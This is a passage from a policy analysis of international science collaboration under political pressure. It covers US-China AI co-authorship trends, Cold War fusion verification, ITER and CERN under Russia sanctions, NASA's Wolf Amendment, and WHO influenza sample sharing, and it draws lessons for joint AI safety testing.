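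Part of the disagreement may come from whether joint papers are measured by number or by share. Chinese output has grown so fast that joint papers can become a smaller share of the total while their number holds steady. For example, WIRED found 141 papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at NeurIPS 2025, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

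These figures fit the remark by Ren Mengye, the conference's former communications chair, that he sees "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries, but they don't suggest a collapse in 2025. The 2026 conference is a better test, because authors submitted their papers after the dispute over its sanctions rule.

Counts by institution also miss much of the exchange. If a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford writes a paper with her American supervisor, it counts as only American. If she goes to Toronto instead, the supervisor loses a colleague, but the number of joint US–Chinese papers in the data doesn't fall. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it was now very hard to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. That is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the larger fall that Flynn and colleagues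 found among graduates of top universities.

European collaboration with China, by contrast, grew. MERICS found more than twice as many joint European-Chinese AI papers in 2021 as in 2017, and the share of British AI papers with a Chinese co-author rose from 11% to 21%. Some Chinese researchers may have replaced American partners with European ones, but the American decline can't explain all of the growth, which began before 2019.

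The evidence for safety papers alone is the count by Bucknall and colleagues, which ranks China first among American authors' foreign partners. The count has no comparison group and doesn't estimate losses. China could stay first even if the number of US-China papers fell, as long as the number of US-British papers also fell or started much lower. The count also stops in 2022, so it can't show how the Entity List additions of 2025 or the disputes over access to models in 2026 affected safety research.

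### Do fewer joint papers mean less safety?

Most American safety papers have no foreign author, so most of the published work would remain even if every joint US–Chinese paper disappeared. But these figures could understate the damage. If safety resembles the fields that Aghion and colleagues studied, losing a co-author often means losing the whole paper, and Chinese researchers suffer most in fields that Americans dominate, such as AI safety.

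Jia and colleagues found that American scientists made up for part of the drop in joint papers by writing more with other Americans, but citations to those all-American papers fell too. In *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, Simon (2026) argues that a more closed system would need major new investment to replace the students and postdoctoral researchers who used to come from China, and finds limited evidence that the US is making that investment. AI safety researchers may find it easier than chemists to replace lost collaborations, because losing a partner in Beijing rarely means losing access to a specialised machine as well.

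Open publication also limits the damage, since Chinese researchers can still read American papers. But Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016 the share of citations that research teams in China gave to American papers fell by about 6.5%, relative to their citations of British papers. The fall was steeper for recent, highly cited work. Americans kept citing Chinese papers about as often as before. Some knowledge therefore seems to spread through people, even when the paper is available to everyone. The effect is probably weaker in AI, because researchers post most of their papers free online before journals publish them.

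The pandemic can explain only part of the decline. The drop in American scientists' citations was visible in 2019, and Flynn and colleagues' data end that year, before the pandemic began. In 2021, joint US–Chinese papers fell by 5% while international papers as a whole rose by 7%. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28) and the United States of America* (2022) attributes more of the change to politics than to the pandemic.

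The effects of China's own policies are harder to separate out. In March 2020 the government stopped rewarding academics for publishing in international journals, which would have reduced joint papers even if relations with Washington had been good. It has also spent years trying to bring Chinese scientists home. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, notes that China's last two Five-Year Plans have no separate section on international scientific cooperation, unlike the plan for 2016 to 2020, but warns against reading this as a loss of interest. Simple counts of joint papers don't account for any of these policies. The comparison groups account for some of them, since ending the rewards for international publication should affect researchers with European partners as well as those with American ones.

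A larger problem is that papers are a poor measure of safety, because a method makes AI safer only when developers use it. Joint work may matter most for making developers more willing to adopt safeguards. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, would probably trust a safeguard more if Chinese researchers had helped to design and test it. Citation data don't measure that trust, and they don't show when an American laboratory decided not to send a private warning about a dangerous flaw.

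### The security gained

Some of the lost collaboration was risky, and the policies were meant to prevent it. ASPI presents the fall in joint research as a sign that measures against China's exploitation of foreign research are working. CSIS, in a commentary on the work of Jia and colleagues, accepts that reducing Chinese access to American research may be desirable for national security whatever the wider effects, but wants policymakers to know the downsides. The large share of European-Chinese AI papers with authors from military-linked institutions suggests that the concern has some basis.

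None of the loss estimates measures this benefit. Citation databases don't record what a weapons laboratory failed to learn, so a 10% loss may or may not have been justified. The estimates do show that the policy was an inefficient way to hold China back. Aghion and colleagues judge the loss per affected Chinese researcher to be about as large as the loss Jia and colleagues found per American, and they see no change in the upward trend of Chinese science. A supporter of the policy could reply that it affected more Chinese researchers than Americans, and that 12,000 fewer top papers in a year is a considerable setback for a rival.

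Whether lost collaboration harms AI safety more than it protects national security depends on which projects disappeared. Bucknall and colleagues think that verification methods and shared safety protocols are particularly well suited to cooperation between rivals, while joint tests for biological or nuclear weapons knowledge could reveal national secrets. Losing a joint paper on verification reduces safety somewhat and protects very little. The existing counts do not separate these two kinds of work.

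## Fusion: verification across the Cold War and ITER under sanctions

During the Cold War, Britain and the Soviet Union tried joint verification in nuclear fusion research. Fusion researchers heat light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei merge and release energy. Governments at first kept the work secret because a fusion reactor could also have made material for bombs.

The Soviet government took that use seriously. In 1951 the physicist Andrei Sakharov calculated that his proposed reactor could make up to 100 grams of tritium a day for hydrogen bombs, or 80 times that amount of a uranium isotope for atomic bombs, according to *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov, 2001). Even top-secret Soviet reports used code words, such as "goo" for plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens)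 and "altitude" for its temperature. One prominent theorist lost his job in 1952 because he knew someone who had emigrated.

### From secrecy to Geneva

By 1955 the Soviet Union's experiments were stuck at about 350,000 degrees, far too cold for fusion, and Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet nuclear programme, decided to declassify the research. In April 1956 he went to Britain with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and lectured to 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's leading nuclear research centre. He showed them equations and photographs of Soviet experiments and admitted that he couldn't explain some of the results.

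The British physicists learned that the Soviets had been trying much the same things. ITER, the international project now building a fusion reactor in France, recounts in *60 years ago* that some Western officials, especially in the US, suspected a trick to make naive scientists give away secrets. Three weeks after the lecture, the British minister R. A. Butler told Parliament that it did not require "any special acceleration" of Britain's own declassification (Hansard, 1956).

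The US and Britain took two more years to declassify their programmes completely. Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) reported that they announced this at the end of August 1958, just before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, and warned that useful fusion power might still be many years away. The Soviets published their own papers in four volumes. All three governments gave up little by publishing, because none had a working reactor to protect or a quick route to one.

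Openness unexpectedly put a Soviet fusion machine called T-3 at risk. Kurchatov was so impressed by the stellarator, an American design shown at Geneva, that he pressed his colleagues to switch to it and stop building T-3. Two Soviet theorists argued for finishing T-3, which survived and ten years later was the most important fusion machine in the world.

### The T-3 measurement

T-3 was a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which strong magnetic fields keep the plasma away from the walls. In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich, the head of Soviet fusion research, reported at a conference in Novosibirsk that T-3 had reached about 10 million degrees and held its plasma for more than 10 milliseconds. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, these results were an order of magnitude better than those of any other machine.

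Many Western scientists didn't believe it. They had reason to be careful. Ten years earlier, Harwell had announced a record temperature in its own machine, ZETA, and then had to withdraw the claim. The neutrons it had taken for a sign of fusion came from instabilities in the plasma.

To settle such doubts, Artsimovich had already suggested in 1967 to Bas Pease of Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, that Culham send a team to check the Soviet measurements, according to the biographical memoir *Derek Robinson* (Connor and Windsor, 2011). Culham had the best method for measuring plasma temperature, which it had developed on ZETA. At Novosibirsk, the two sides agreed on the visit.

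One member of the team, 27-year-old Derek Robinson, was already about to leave for Moscow under an exchange agreement between Culham and the Kurchatov Institute, which had built T-3. He arrived in October 1968, about six weeks after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. Neither government relaxed its rules much. The British authorities required him to bring "a reliable person", so he took his wife, whom he had married that March. The Soviet authorities kept the couple within 50 kilometres of Moscow unless they had special permission, and refused small favours even when Artsimovich asked for them.

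The rest of the team followed in spring 1969 with five tonnes of equipment. Nobody has clearly explained how they got permission to export it. Western governments used shared embargo lists to restrict sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc, a system that *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024) examines from the British side. Culham Centre for Fusion Energy's *Mike's laser quest recalled in new book* reports that the British government specially approved the trip because the work was important, but doesn't mention an export licence. The approval may have covered the laser as well as the people.

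There were security risks on both sides. According to Corfield (2013), in *A fusion of minds*, the Kurchatov Institute housed the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, and British intelligence was worried because one of the visitors, Mike Forrest, knew sensitive information. The KGB also eavesdropped. In ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*, Forrest says that when the Robinsons remarked over breakfast that a kitchen bulb had burnt out, someone replaced it before Marion Robinson got back from the shops.

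### How to take a plasma's temperature

An ordinary thermometer would not survive 10 million degrees, so the team measured the temperature with light, using a technique called Thomson scattering. They fired a ruby laser into the plasma, where electrons scattered a little of the light towards a detector. Electrons moving towards the detector shorten the wavelength of the light they scatter, and those moving away lengthen it, much as a siren's pitch changes when an ambulance passes. Hotter electrons move faster, so they spread the laser's single colour over a wider range of wavelengths. The width of that range grows with the square root of the temperature, so a plasma that spreads the light twice as widely as another is four times as hot.

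The measurement was difficult because a fusion plasma is extremely thin and scatters very little light. When the team first fired the laser into the T-3 plasma, they saw no signal because impurities in the plasma glowed far more brightly than expected and drowned it out. Robinson then fitted a fast optical switch, which squeezed a tenth of the original energy into a pulse of 20 to 30 billionths of a second. The detector had to collect light only for that instant, so it picked up far less of the glow. The stronger beam then made bubbles in a quartz prism that directed it into the machine, which Robinson also had to fix.

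The signal appeared in July. By 6 August the team had 88 measurements, with temperatures above 1,000 electronvolts, or more than 10 million degrees. ZETA had reached 172 electronvolts, about 2 million degrees. The team also measured the temperature at different points across the plasma, whereas the Soviets had reported an average.

Robinson presented the results in Dubna, near Moscow, that September, and *Nature* published them in November. The abstract of *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) reports temperatures from 100 to 1,000 electronvolts, which agreed with other methods wherever the team could compare them directly. The main result was that Artsimovich's temperature claims were correct. Robinson's obituary in *Physics Today* says T-3 exceeded the Soviet claims, which is fair for the density, 50% higher than the Soviets had thought, and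 for a December run that reached 1,500 electronvolts.

Other laboratories acted on it at once. Princeton converted its main stellarator into a tokamak, which matched T-3's results six months later. Laboratories in France, Germany and Japan also took up the design.

The Soviets risked embarrassment by inviting a rival to check their work. They also let the British fit new windows into the machine and gave up their lead, since Princeton could now copy the design with confidence. In return, they got confirmation that no Soviet paper could have provided. The British brought their own instruments and understood them better than their hosts did, so nobody could easily accuse them of repeating what they had been told. Volodya Sannikov, a Soviet physicist, co-wrote the paper, which made the result harder for either side to disown.

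Even afterwards, official friendliness had limits. American physicists helped another Kurchatov researcher, Mikhail Ioffe, win a prize from the Ford company or foundation, but Soviet officials made him refuse it, and his relations with colleagues abroad suffered.

### ITER, a reactor built from members' parts

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva that their countries would work together on fusion. Their agreement grew into ITER, a tokamak that the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US are building in southern France. It is designed to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating.

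The members contribute largely in kind, by building parts of the reactor and shipping them to France. Russia's share is 9.1%, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. Its state nuclear company, Rosatom, lists 25 systems that Russia must supply, including one of the six giant ring-shaped magnets that surround the plasma, as well as electrical equipment that protects the superconducting magnets.

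This arrangement makes the members depend on one another. If the others pushed Russia out, they would have to find another manufacturer for parts designed for this one machine, and Russia would lose access to a reactor it could hardly afford to build alone.

The treaty adds legal protection. Harici reports that ITER's rules don't let members expel another member. ITER also has the privileges and immunities of an international organisation, which typically shield its property and official work from national authorities. A hostile government can't simply send in inspectors or seize a component, as it could at a private laboratory.

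A treaty alone doesn't get a shipment through customs, so the EU also wrote exceptions into its sanctions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2014), the main EU law restricting trade with Russia, has become much stricter since 2022. It bans EU support for Russian state bodies but explicitly exempts cooperation under the ITER agreement. Several of its other bans have exceptions for civil nuclear work, including research. These exceptions don't generally permit trade with Rosatom, so an importer still has to check which ban applies to each component.

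Russian parts kept arriving. An ITER spokesman told the news service Science|Business that electrical equipment was coming overland with only "minor delays" (*ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*). The giant magnet should have left St Petersburg for Marseille in May 2022, but Science|Business reported that it sailed months later because ITER had difficulty finding a ship. An exemption lets shipowners carry Russian cargo but doesn't oblige them to. ITER didn't need the magnet for a few years, so the delay didn't slow the project as a whole.

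ITER was already years behind schedule for other reasons. In 2013 its managers expected to produce the first plasma in 2020, but the reactor is still under construction. Any member that falls behind can delay the rest, even when diplomatic relations are good. In 2014 and 2015 the US Senate tried unsuccessfully to withdraw the country from the project, so American funding was in doubt well before Russia's became a concern.

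Critics think the protection works too well. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from the Ukrainian news outlet European Pravda, calls ITER a sanctions exception that serves the aggressor. It argues that Russian institutes gain access to advanced materials and technology, some of which could have military uses. The objection has some force, because participation brings Russia knowledge as well as obligations. But expelling Russia would also harm the six other members, which makes the arrangement so durable.

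### CERN lets an agreement lapse

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, took the opposite course. Russia was an observer there, not a member, and its institutes took part under a cooperation agreement that normally renewed itself every five years. After the invasion of Ukraine, CERN's governing council suspended Russia's observer status. In June 2022 it moved towards ending the agreement, and in December 2023 it confirmed that it would. The agreement expired on 30 November 2024, five months after a similar one with Belarus. CERN could end the cooperation by not renewing the agreement, so it didn't need to expel anyone or break a treaty.

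Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that Russian researchers who already held CERN passes in the spring and summer of 2022 could stay until the last day, but CERN issued no new passes to people from Russian institutes. The council's resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, exempts Russian citizens who work for institutes elsewhere. A physicist from Novosibirsk could therefore continue by taking a job in Germany. The American order on Anthropic's models instead applied by nationality, regardless of employer.

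Published counts of the people affected vary because they come from different dates and cover different groups. In September 2024 a CERN spokesman said just under 500 people were linked to Russian institutes, according to Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (blue News, 2024) reported that there were fewer than 350 on the eve of the deadline, most of whom didn't live in Geneva. About 15 Belarusians had already lost their places.

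About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* reports that this figure included several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, which has a separate agreement with CERN. Because that agreement survived, the later counts probably leave them out, so the difference between the counts does not mean that 650 scientists left.

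The Dubna institute is in Russia but belongs to 16 countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR* confirms that the CERN council decided not to end its agreement with the institute. The council kept the limits it had imposed in March 2022. CERN and Dubna staff may not sit on each other's scientific councils, and the two institutions no longer hold joint conferences. Scientists told The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, that CERN also planned to stop Russians from using jobs at Dubna to join new projects, though people with existing contracts could stay.

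Multinational ownership evidently helped Dubna, but it didn't guarantee normal relations. CERN's researchers disagreed about the break with Russia. Some wanted to condemn the war, while others thought a laboratory should keep communication open between hostile countries. ITER's managers had less choice, since the members had settled the question by treaty long before the war.

### Why AI is a harder case

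AI safety has no equivalent of the ITER treaty. Such a treaty would be more durable than a memorandum like the suspended US-British technology deal, but ITER's rule against expulsion is the part governments would be least willing to accept for AI. For example, the United States would have to promise to keep working with China through a crisis over Taiwan.

Mutual dependence is also difficult to create in AI safety research. ITER can't use a Russian magnet until it arrives, whereas a safety test can be copied electronically. If Chinese and American testers each wrote half of a test, either side could keep the other's half and leave. Shared work that needs new contributions every year, such as updated tests for new models, would give both sides more reason to stay.

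Fusion scientists could cooperate partly because their research had moved away from weapons, although their laboratories still did weapons work. AI tests for hacking or biological weapons are still closely tied to weapons. Tests of whether a model deceives its users are closer to the T-3 case, because a Chinese team could measure deception in an American model without learning how to make anything harmful.

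Money is a bigger obstacle in AI. Artsimovich had no customers and no competitor about to sell fusion power, which still has no commercial plant. An AI company that lets in a rival country's testers risks a product that already earns billions. An AI model is also much easier to copy than a fusion machine. Princeton needed six months to match T-3, even with a large machine ready to convert, but a thief who gets a model's weights has the whole model as soon as the transfer finishes. Even a tester who sees only the model's answers could use them to train another model, a technique called distillation.

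The Moscow visit suggests a way to limit that risk. Culham's team brought their instruments to the tokamak and took the measurements home. AI testers could similarly bring their own questions and software to a developer's premises, run them on the developer's computers and take away only agreed results. The developer would have to trust the visitors' software, and the visitors would have to trust that they were testing the real model, which is harder to confirm than the presence of a tokamak.

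An American and a Chinese team would also need to agree before the visit on what they were measuring and how. AI test scores depend on the setup, as the international network found, much more than temperature readings do. A temperature means the same thing in Moscow as at Culham, so the British could compare theirs with Soviet readings from other instruments.

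## Space: a ban with China beside an exemption for Russia

A joint space station needs government permission for decades, whereas the British physicists who measured T-3's temperature needed it for one trip. American law treats the two most obvious partners, China and Russia, in opposite ways. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA, the US space agency, from nearly all direct cooperation with China. But it has repeatedly exempted NASA from laws that could have ended its work with Russia, even though Russia is under much heavier American sanctions.

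### What the Wolf Amendment forbids

The ban is named after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA. Its main clause, quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*, bars NASA and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) from spending money on any "bilateral policy, program, order, or contract" with China or a Chinese-owned company. NASA also can't pay to host official Chinese visitors. The ban is part of NASA's annual spending law, so it would lapse if Congress stopped renewing it, but Congress has renewed it for 15 years.

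NASA can make exceptions to the ban. A 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, which would write the ban into a second law, sets out the procedure. After consulting the FBI, NASA must certify that an activity poses "no risk" of giving China technology or data that matters for national or economic security, and that it won't knowingly involve officials whom the US has found directly involved in human rights violations. NASA must send the certification to the FBI and four congressional committees at least 30 days before the activity, with the agenda, main participants, place and date. SpaceNews describes the existing route as needing permission from Congress, but the bill requires only notice. The "no risk" standard is probably the harder part, since few officials would want to certify that a project carries no risk at all.

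Much contact with Chinese scientists remains legal. Wolf wrote that his law "primarily restricts bilateral, not multilateral, meetings", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban*. A NASA scientist can therefore give a talk at an international conference with Chinese colleagues in the audience. The ban applies to the use of NASA's money, so an American professor can work with a Chinese laboratory on other funds. It covers the Chinese state, its official visitors and Chinese companies, but not all Chinese citizens.

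### The Kepler conference

NASA managers misread these limits within three years. In March 2013 a Chinese contractor at a NASA centre in Virginia was arrested as he tried to leave the country. His computer held nothing sensitive, but at Wolf's urging NASA's head, Charles Bolden, stopped issuing new passes to citizens of China and several other countries while the agency reviewed its background checks. Physics Today's *Ban on US-China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that organisers of a conference at the Ames Research Center in California turned away six Chinese scientists that autumn out of "extreme caution", because they wrongly thought the freeze was still in force.

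The conference was about planets outside the solar system. Geoffrey Marcy, an astronomer at Berkeley, refused to attend, pointing out that the planets were "trillions of miles away", according to Sheridan's *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate'* (2013). Debra Fischer of Yale threatened to withdraw her team after Ames rejected her postdoctoral researcher, Ji Wang. The rejection letters had cited Wolf's law instead of the temporary freeze, according to Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013).

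On 8 October Wolf wrote to Bolden asking him to correct the record. Bolden replied two days later and blamed mid-level managers at Ames (*Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter*, 2013). NASA let the scientists reapply, and the astronomers called off their boycott (*Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*, Physics World).

NeurIPS made a similar mistake in 2026 and also backed down under threat of a boycott. Wolf was right about the text of his law, but he had pushed for the freeze that confused the managers, and he controlled their agency's budget, so they had good reason to refuse anyone whose eligibility was in doubt. The correction came quickly because Wolf was still in Congress and didn't want the blame. Researchers caught by an older or more obscure rule can't count on such a quick correction.

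### Moon dust and locked accounts

China's Chang'e-5 probe brought back 1,731 grams of Moon rock and soil in 2020. In November 2023, China invited foreign scientists to apply for samples. The space journalist Leonard David reports that Bill Nelson, then NASA's head, certified to Congress that the agency meant to let researchers it funded apply. But NASA and China's space agency couldn't agree on loan terms, and the funding ban applied to the project again.

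One of the applicants, Timothy Glotch of Stony Brook University in New York, went ahead without NASA. His university paid for his travel and analysis, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Stony Brook Researcher Granted Access to Rare Lunar Samples*. In April 2025 China named seven institutions in six countries that would get samples, including Stony Brook and Brown University. Science (2025) reported that Chinese researchers still couldn't study NASA's own Moon samples because of congressional restrictions.

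In this case the ban mostly changed who paid. Glotch's project was small enough for a university to fund, and its cargo posed very little threat. A laboratory that needed several million dollars would probably have had to give up. The certification made the project legal under American law, but China could still have refused the terms.

NASA then went well beyond what the Wolf Amendment required. From 5 September 2025 it barred Chinese nationals from its computer systems and meetings, even if they had valid US visas. They had previously been able to contribute as students or contractors, though not as staff, according to AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025). NASA confirmed that it had restricted their access to its "facilities, materials, and network" to protect its work. In 2013 its leaders had called a similar exclusion a mistake by junior managers,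 but this one was deliberate, so it couldn't be reversed just by showing that the law didn't require it.

The White House budget office wants to apply the amendment's approach to all federal grants. The preamble to its proposed rule, published on 29 May 2026, cites the Wolf Amendment as an example, AIP reports. The rule would also cover countries other than China, according to Debevoise's *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration* (2026). The proposal drew nearly half a million public comments. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88% negative, according to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026). A stopgap funding law delayed the rule's planned start from October to December.

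This rule could affect AI safety far more than anything NASA does, because many university computer scientists depend on federal grants. Representative Moolenaar's bill would have a similar effect but has to pass both houses of Congress. The budget office can issue its rule without a vote, although Debevoise expects lawsuits that may delay it.

### Did the ban slow China down?

The ban didn't stop China's progress in space. In the past five years China has launched its own space station, Tiangong, and collected the first soil from the far side of the Moon, and it plans a permanent Moon settlement by 2040, according to CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026).

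Some critics go further and claim that China built its own space station because the amendment had excluded it from the international one (Space Daily, *China was effectively shut out of the International Space Station*, 2026). The dates don't fit this claim well. In 1992, China's leaders approved a programme that was to end in a space station, and the first small test station went up in September 2011, only months after Wolf's law passed. Exclusion may have made the Chinese station a higher priority, but the project was already well under way.

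It is hard to know whether China would have advanced faster with NASA's help, because we can't observe how its space programme would have developed without the ban. Supporters of the ban can reasonably argue that joint missions would have taught China useful things about rockets and spacecraft, which have military uses. The Washington Examiner's *Stop letting China exploit NASA research* (2026) argues that sensitive research still reaches China and that Congress should strengthen the law.

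The ban is harder to defend as a way of changing China's behaviour. China has no conditions it could meet to have the ban lifted, since exceptions depend on the activity and not on the Chinese government's conduct. Bian Zhigang, the deputy head of China's space agency, said in June 2024 that the law was "the source of the obstacle" to cooperation, according to AP's *China says U.S. should 'remove obstacles'* (2024). China's programme also remains very secretive, and the ban's first thirteen years appear to have done little to change the government's behaviour.

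### How NASA kept buying from Russia

The Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000, which threatened the International Space Station, began as a response to Iran's missile programme. Congress passed it after allegations emerged in 1999 that organisations under Russia's space agency were breaking international limits on transferring missile technology. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005) explains that the act banned US payments to Russia for the station unless the president determined that Russia was acting to prevent such transfers. Unlike the Wolf Amendment, the act set a condition that the other government could meet.

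President Bush announced in 2004 that the space shuttle would retire in 2010, which would leave NASA with only Russia's Soyuz to carry crews to the space station. In 2005 Congress exempted station purchases from the law, which it also extended to Syria and North Korea. It renewed the exemption three times.

| Congress acted in | NASA could buy from Russia until |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 1 January 2012 |
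| 2008 | 1 July 2016 |
| 2013 | 31 December 2020 |
| 2019 | 31 December 2025 |

Congress passed every renewal before the previous exemption ran out. NASA had hoped to be flying crews on new American spacecraft by 2019, but these were late, and *NASA Wins Extensions For Buying Soyuz Seats, Enhanced Use Leasing* describes Congress extending the exemption by five years through a large spending bill instead of waiting for a separate NASA law. But once Russia could see that NASA would keep paying, the ban gave it little reason to change its dealings with Iran.

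The work with Russia needed more than one exemption, because other laws could also have stopped it. When Congress tightened sanctions on Russia in 2017, it excluded NASA's activities. The U.S. Code's *Exception relating to activities of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* also keeps those sanctions from impeding certain Russian supplies. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Commerce Department required licences for many more exports to Russia and began refusing most applications. It kept a case-by-case review for cooperation between government space programmes. This was weaker than an exemption, since exporters had to apply and could be refused, but it meant they could still get permission.

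Russia threatened to leave anyway. Dmitry Rogozin, then head of its space agency, Roscosmos, demanded that Western governments lift sanctions on Russian companies. When they missed his deadline, he said the station's future was in doubt, according to Cheddar's *Russian Space Chief*. Moscow also suspended its approval of a plan to exchange crew seats at one point, Aviation Week's *Russia Suspends Space Station Crew Seat-Swap Agreement* reports. NASA and Roscosmos signed the agreement in July 2022, five months into the war.

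Under the agreement, an American flies on a Soyuz and a Russian flies on an American spacecraft, and neither side pays. The station needs at least one person from each country aboard to operate, and the exchange means that a crew member can still get there if their own country's spacecraft is grounded. In July 2026 Roscosmos agreed to continue the exchange and to operate the station through 2030, two years longer than it had promised, according to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026). The payments exemption was due to end in 2025. The flights have continued, so presumably either Congress has extended the exemption or officials think an unpaid exchange doesn't need it.

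### Why the station survived and ExoMars didn't

The European Space Agency (ESA) stayed in the station partnership but stopped working with Russia on ExoMars, their other big joint project. The mission was to launch a European rover, Rosalind Franklin, to Mars in September 2022 on a Russian rocket and land it with a Russian platform. ESA suspended the mission in March 2022 and formally ended the cooperation that July. It now plans to launch the rover in 2028 with a European lander and American help.

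ESA was responding to the same war in both cases, so its view of Russia can't explain the difference. The rover was still on the ground, so ESA could store it, find other suppliers and wait for a later launch opportunity, though this meant a six-year delay and cost a good deal of money. The station has to be kept running continuously, and the two sides depend on each other to do that. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the power for the Russian half. If either side had left abruptly in 2022, the other would have had trouble operating the station at all.

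The safety of the station's crew also depended on cooperation between the two countries. In December 2022 a Russian Soyuz docked at the station lost its coolant, and NASA prepared a place in an American capsule for the astronaut who had arrived on it, in case the crew had to escape. In June 2026, when air leaks in a tunnel in the Russian section got worse, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American spacecraft while the other two prepared repairs. NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about how dangerous the leaks are, and they can't resolve that without talking to each other.

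NASA's dependence on Russia carries its own risks. Sparkes (2025) wrote in *What would Russia's inability to launch crewed missions mean for the ISS?* that damage at Baikonur, Russia's launch site for crews, could take up to two years to repair. Baikonur was launching crews again by July 2026, but a longer interruption would have left NASA with a problem it couldn't fix.

The exemptions probably did less to sustain cooperation with Russia than NASA's dependence on Russian hardware. Congress passed them because NASA had no other way to reach a station it had already helped build, and a similar clause for ExoMars would not have made ESA want to continue. But without the exemptions, NASA would have had to either pay Russia illegally or leave its astronauts without transport.

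### What AI safety can copy

The space station partnership survived mainly because the United States and Russia depended on each other. Unlike the station or ITER, AI safety research doesn't make rivals depend on each other, and nobody is stranded if American and Chinese testers stop working together. Congress would therefore have less reason to renew an AI safety exemption on time, and a short-term exemption could easily expire during an unrelated dispute.

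The legal drafting is easier to borrow. Station work needed separate protection from the nonproliferation act, the 2017 sanctions and the export controls, and a joint AI test could fall under just as many laws. Distinguishing bilateral from multilateral work would also help, since a Chinese institute could then join a test run by several countries even if a test with the US alone was barred. But the Wolf Amendment's certification route would need to change, because thirty days' notice, though tolerable for a planned evaluation, is much too long for a warning that someone is using a model to attack a power grid.

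The amendment already covers one office involved in AI policy, OSTP, which advises the president on technology. In May 2011, weeks after the law passed, OSTP officials took part in talks with China. The Government Accountability Office concluded that they had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Justice Department lawyers had argued that Congress couldn't use a spending ban to control the president's diplomacy. The amendment doesn't cover the Treasury, which took a leading part in the 2026 AI talks with China, but OSTP's AI specialists could face the same dispute if they joined those talks without a certification.

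## Pandemic science: sharing samples and data under political pressure

Influenza researchers need each other's viruses, much as the space station's partners need each other's hardware. A dangerous new strain can appear in any country, and vaccine makers elsewhere need recent samples of it.

Pandemic science resembles AI safety more closely than fusion or space research does. Knowledge that helps a laboratory design a vaccine can also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Similarly, a test that gets an AI model to plan a cyberattack helps the developer fix the model but can also help a criminal misuse it. In both fields, delay also harms people who had no say in it. A virus keeps spreading while two governments argue over a sample, and people keep downloading a flawed open-weight model while lawyers decide whether a tester may warn its developer.

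### How a flu virus reaches a vaccine maker

The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated a flu network since 1952. Clinics send patient swabs to their national influenza centre, which tests them and forwards some of the viruses it finds to one of seven WHO collaborating centres, including laboratories in Atlanta and Beijing. The collaborating centres study the viruses in detail, and twice a year WHO uses the results to recommend strains for the next seasonal vaccines. Specialised laboratories then prepare fast-growing versions of those strains for manufacturers.

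WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022) describes a global influenza network of 148 national centres in 124 countries that shares about 20,000 virus samples a year. WHO helps poorer countries pay for shipping. For decades countries shared samples by custom, since no treaty required it. The lack of rules had drawbacks for the countries that supplied viruses. *Navigating the policy landscape*, a review of national laws on pathogens, notes that foreign scientists occasionally got samples through informal collaborations without proper national authorisation.

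### Indonesia stops sending samples

Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1, a deadly bird flu that had hit the country hard. An Australian company had reportedly developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO (Fidler 2008, *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*). WHO also acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia complained that poor countries gave their viruses away and then couldn't afford the vaccines.

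Some in the West saw this as "viral blackmail". *Health Diplomacy and the Enduring Relevance of Foreign Policy Interests* calls Indonesia's demands understandable, since the country wanted vaccines for its own people, but adds that the health minister was partly playing to a domestic audience. In March 2007 the US and Japan agreed to give six developing countries, including Indonesia, $18 million towards vaccine manufacturing and a stockpile, but the standoff continued.

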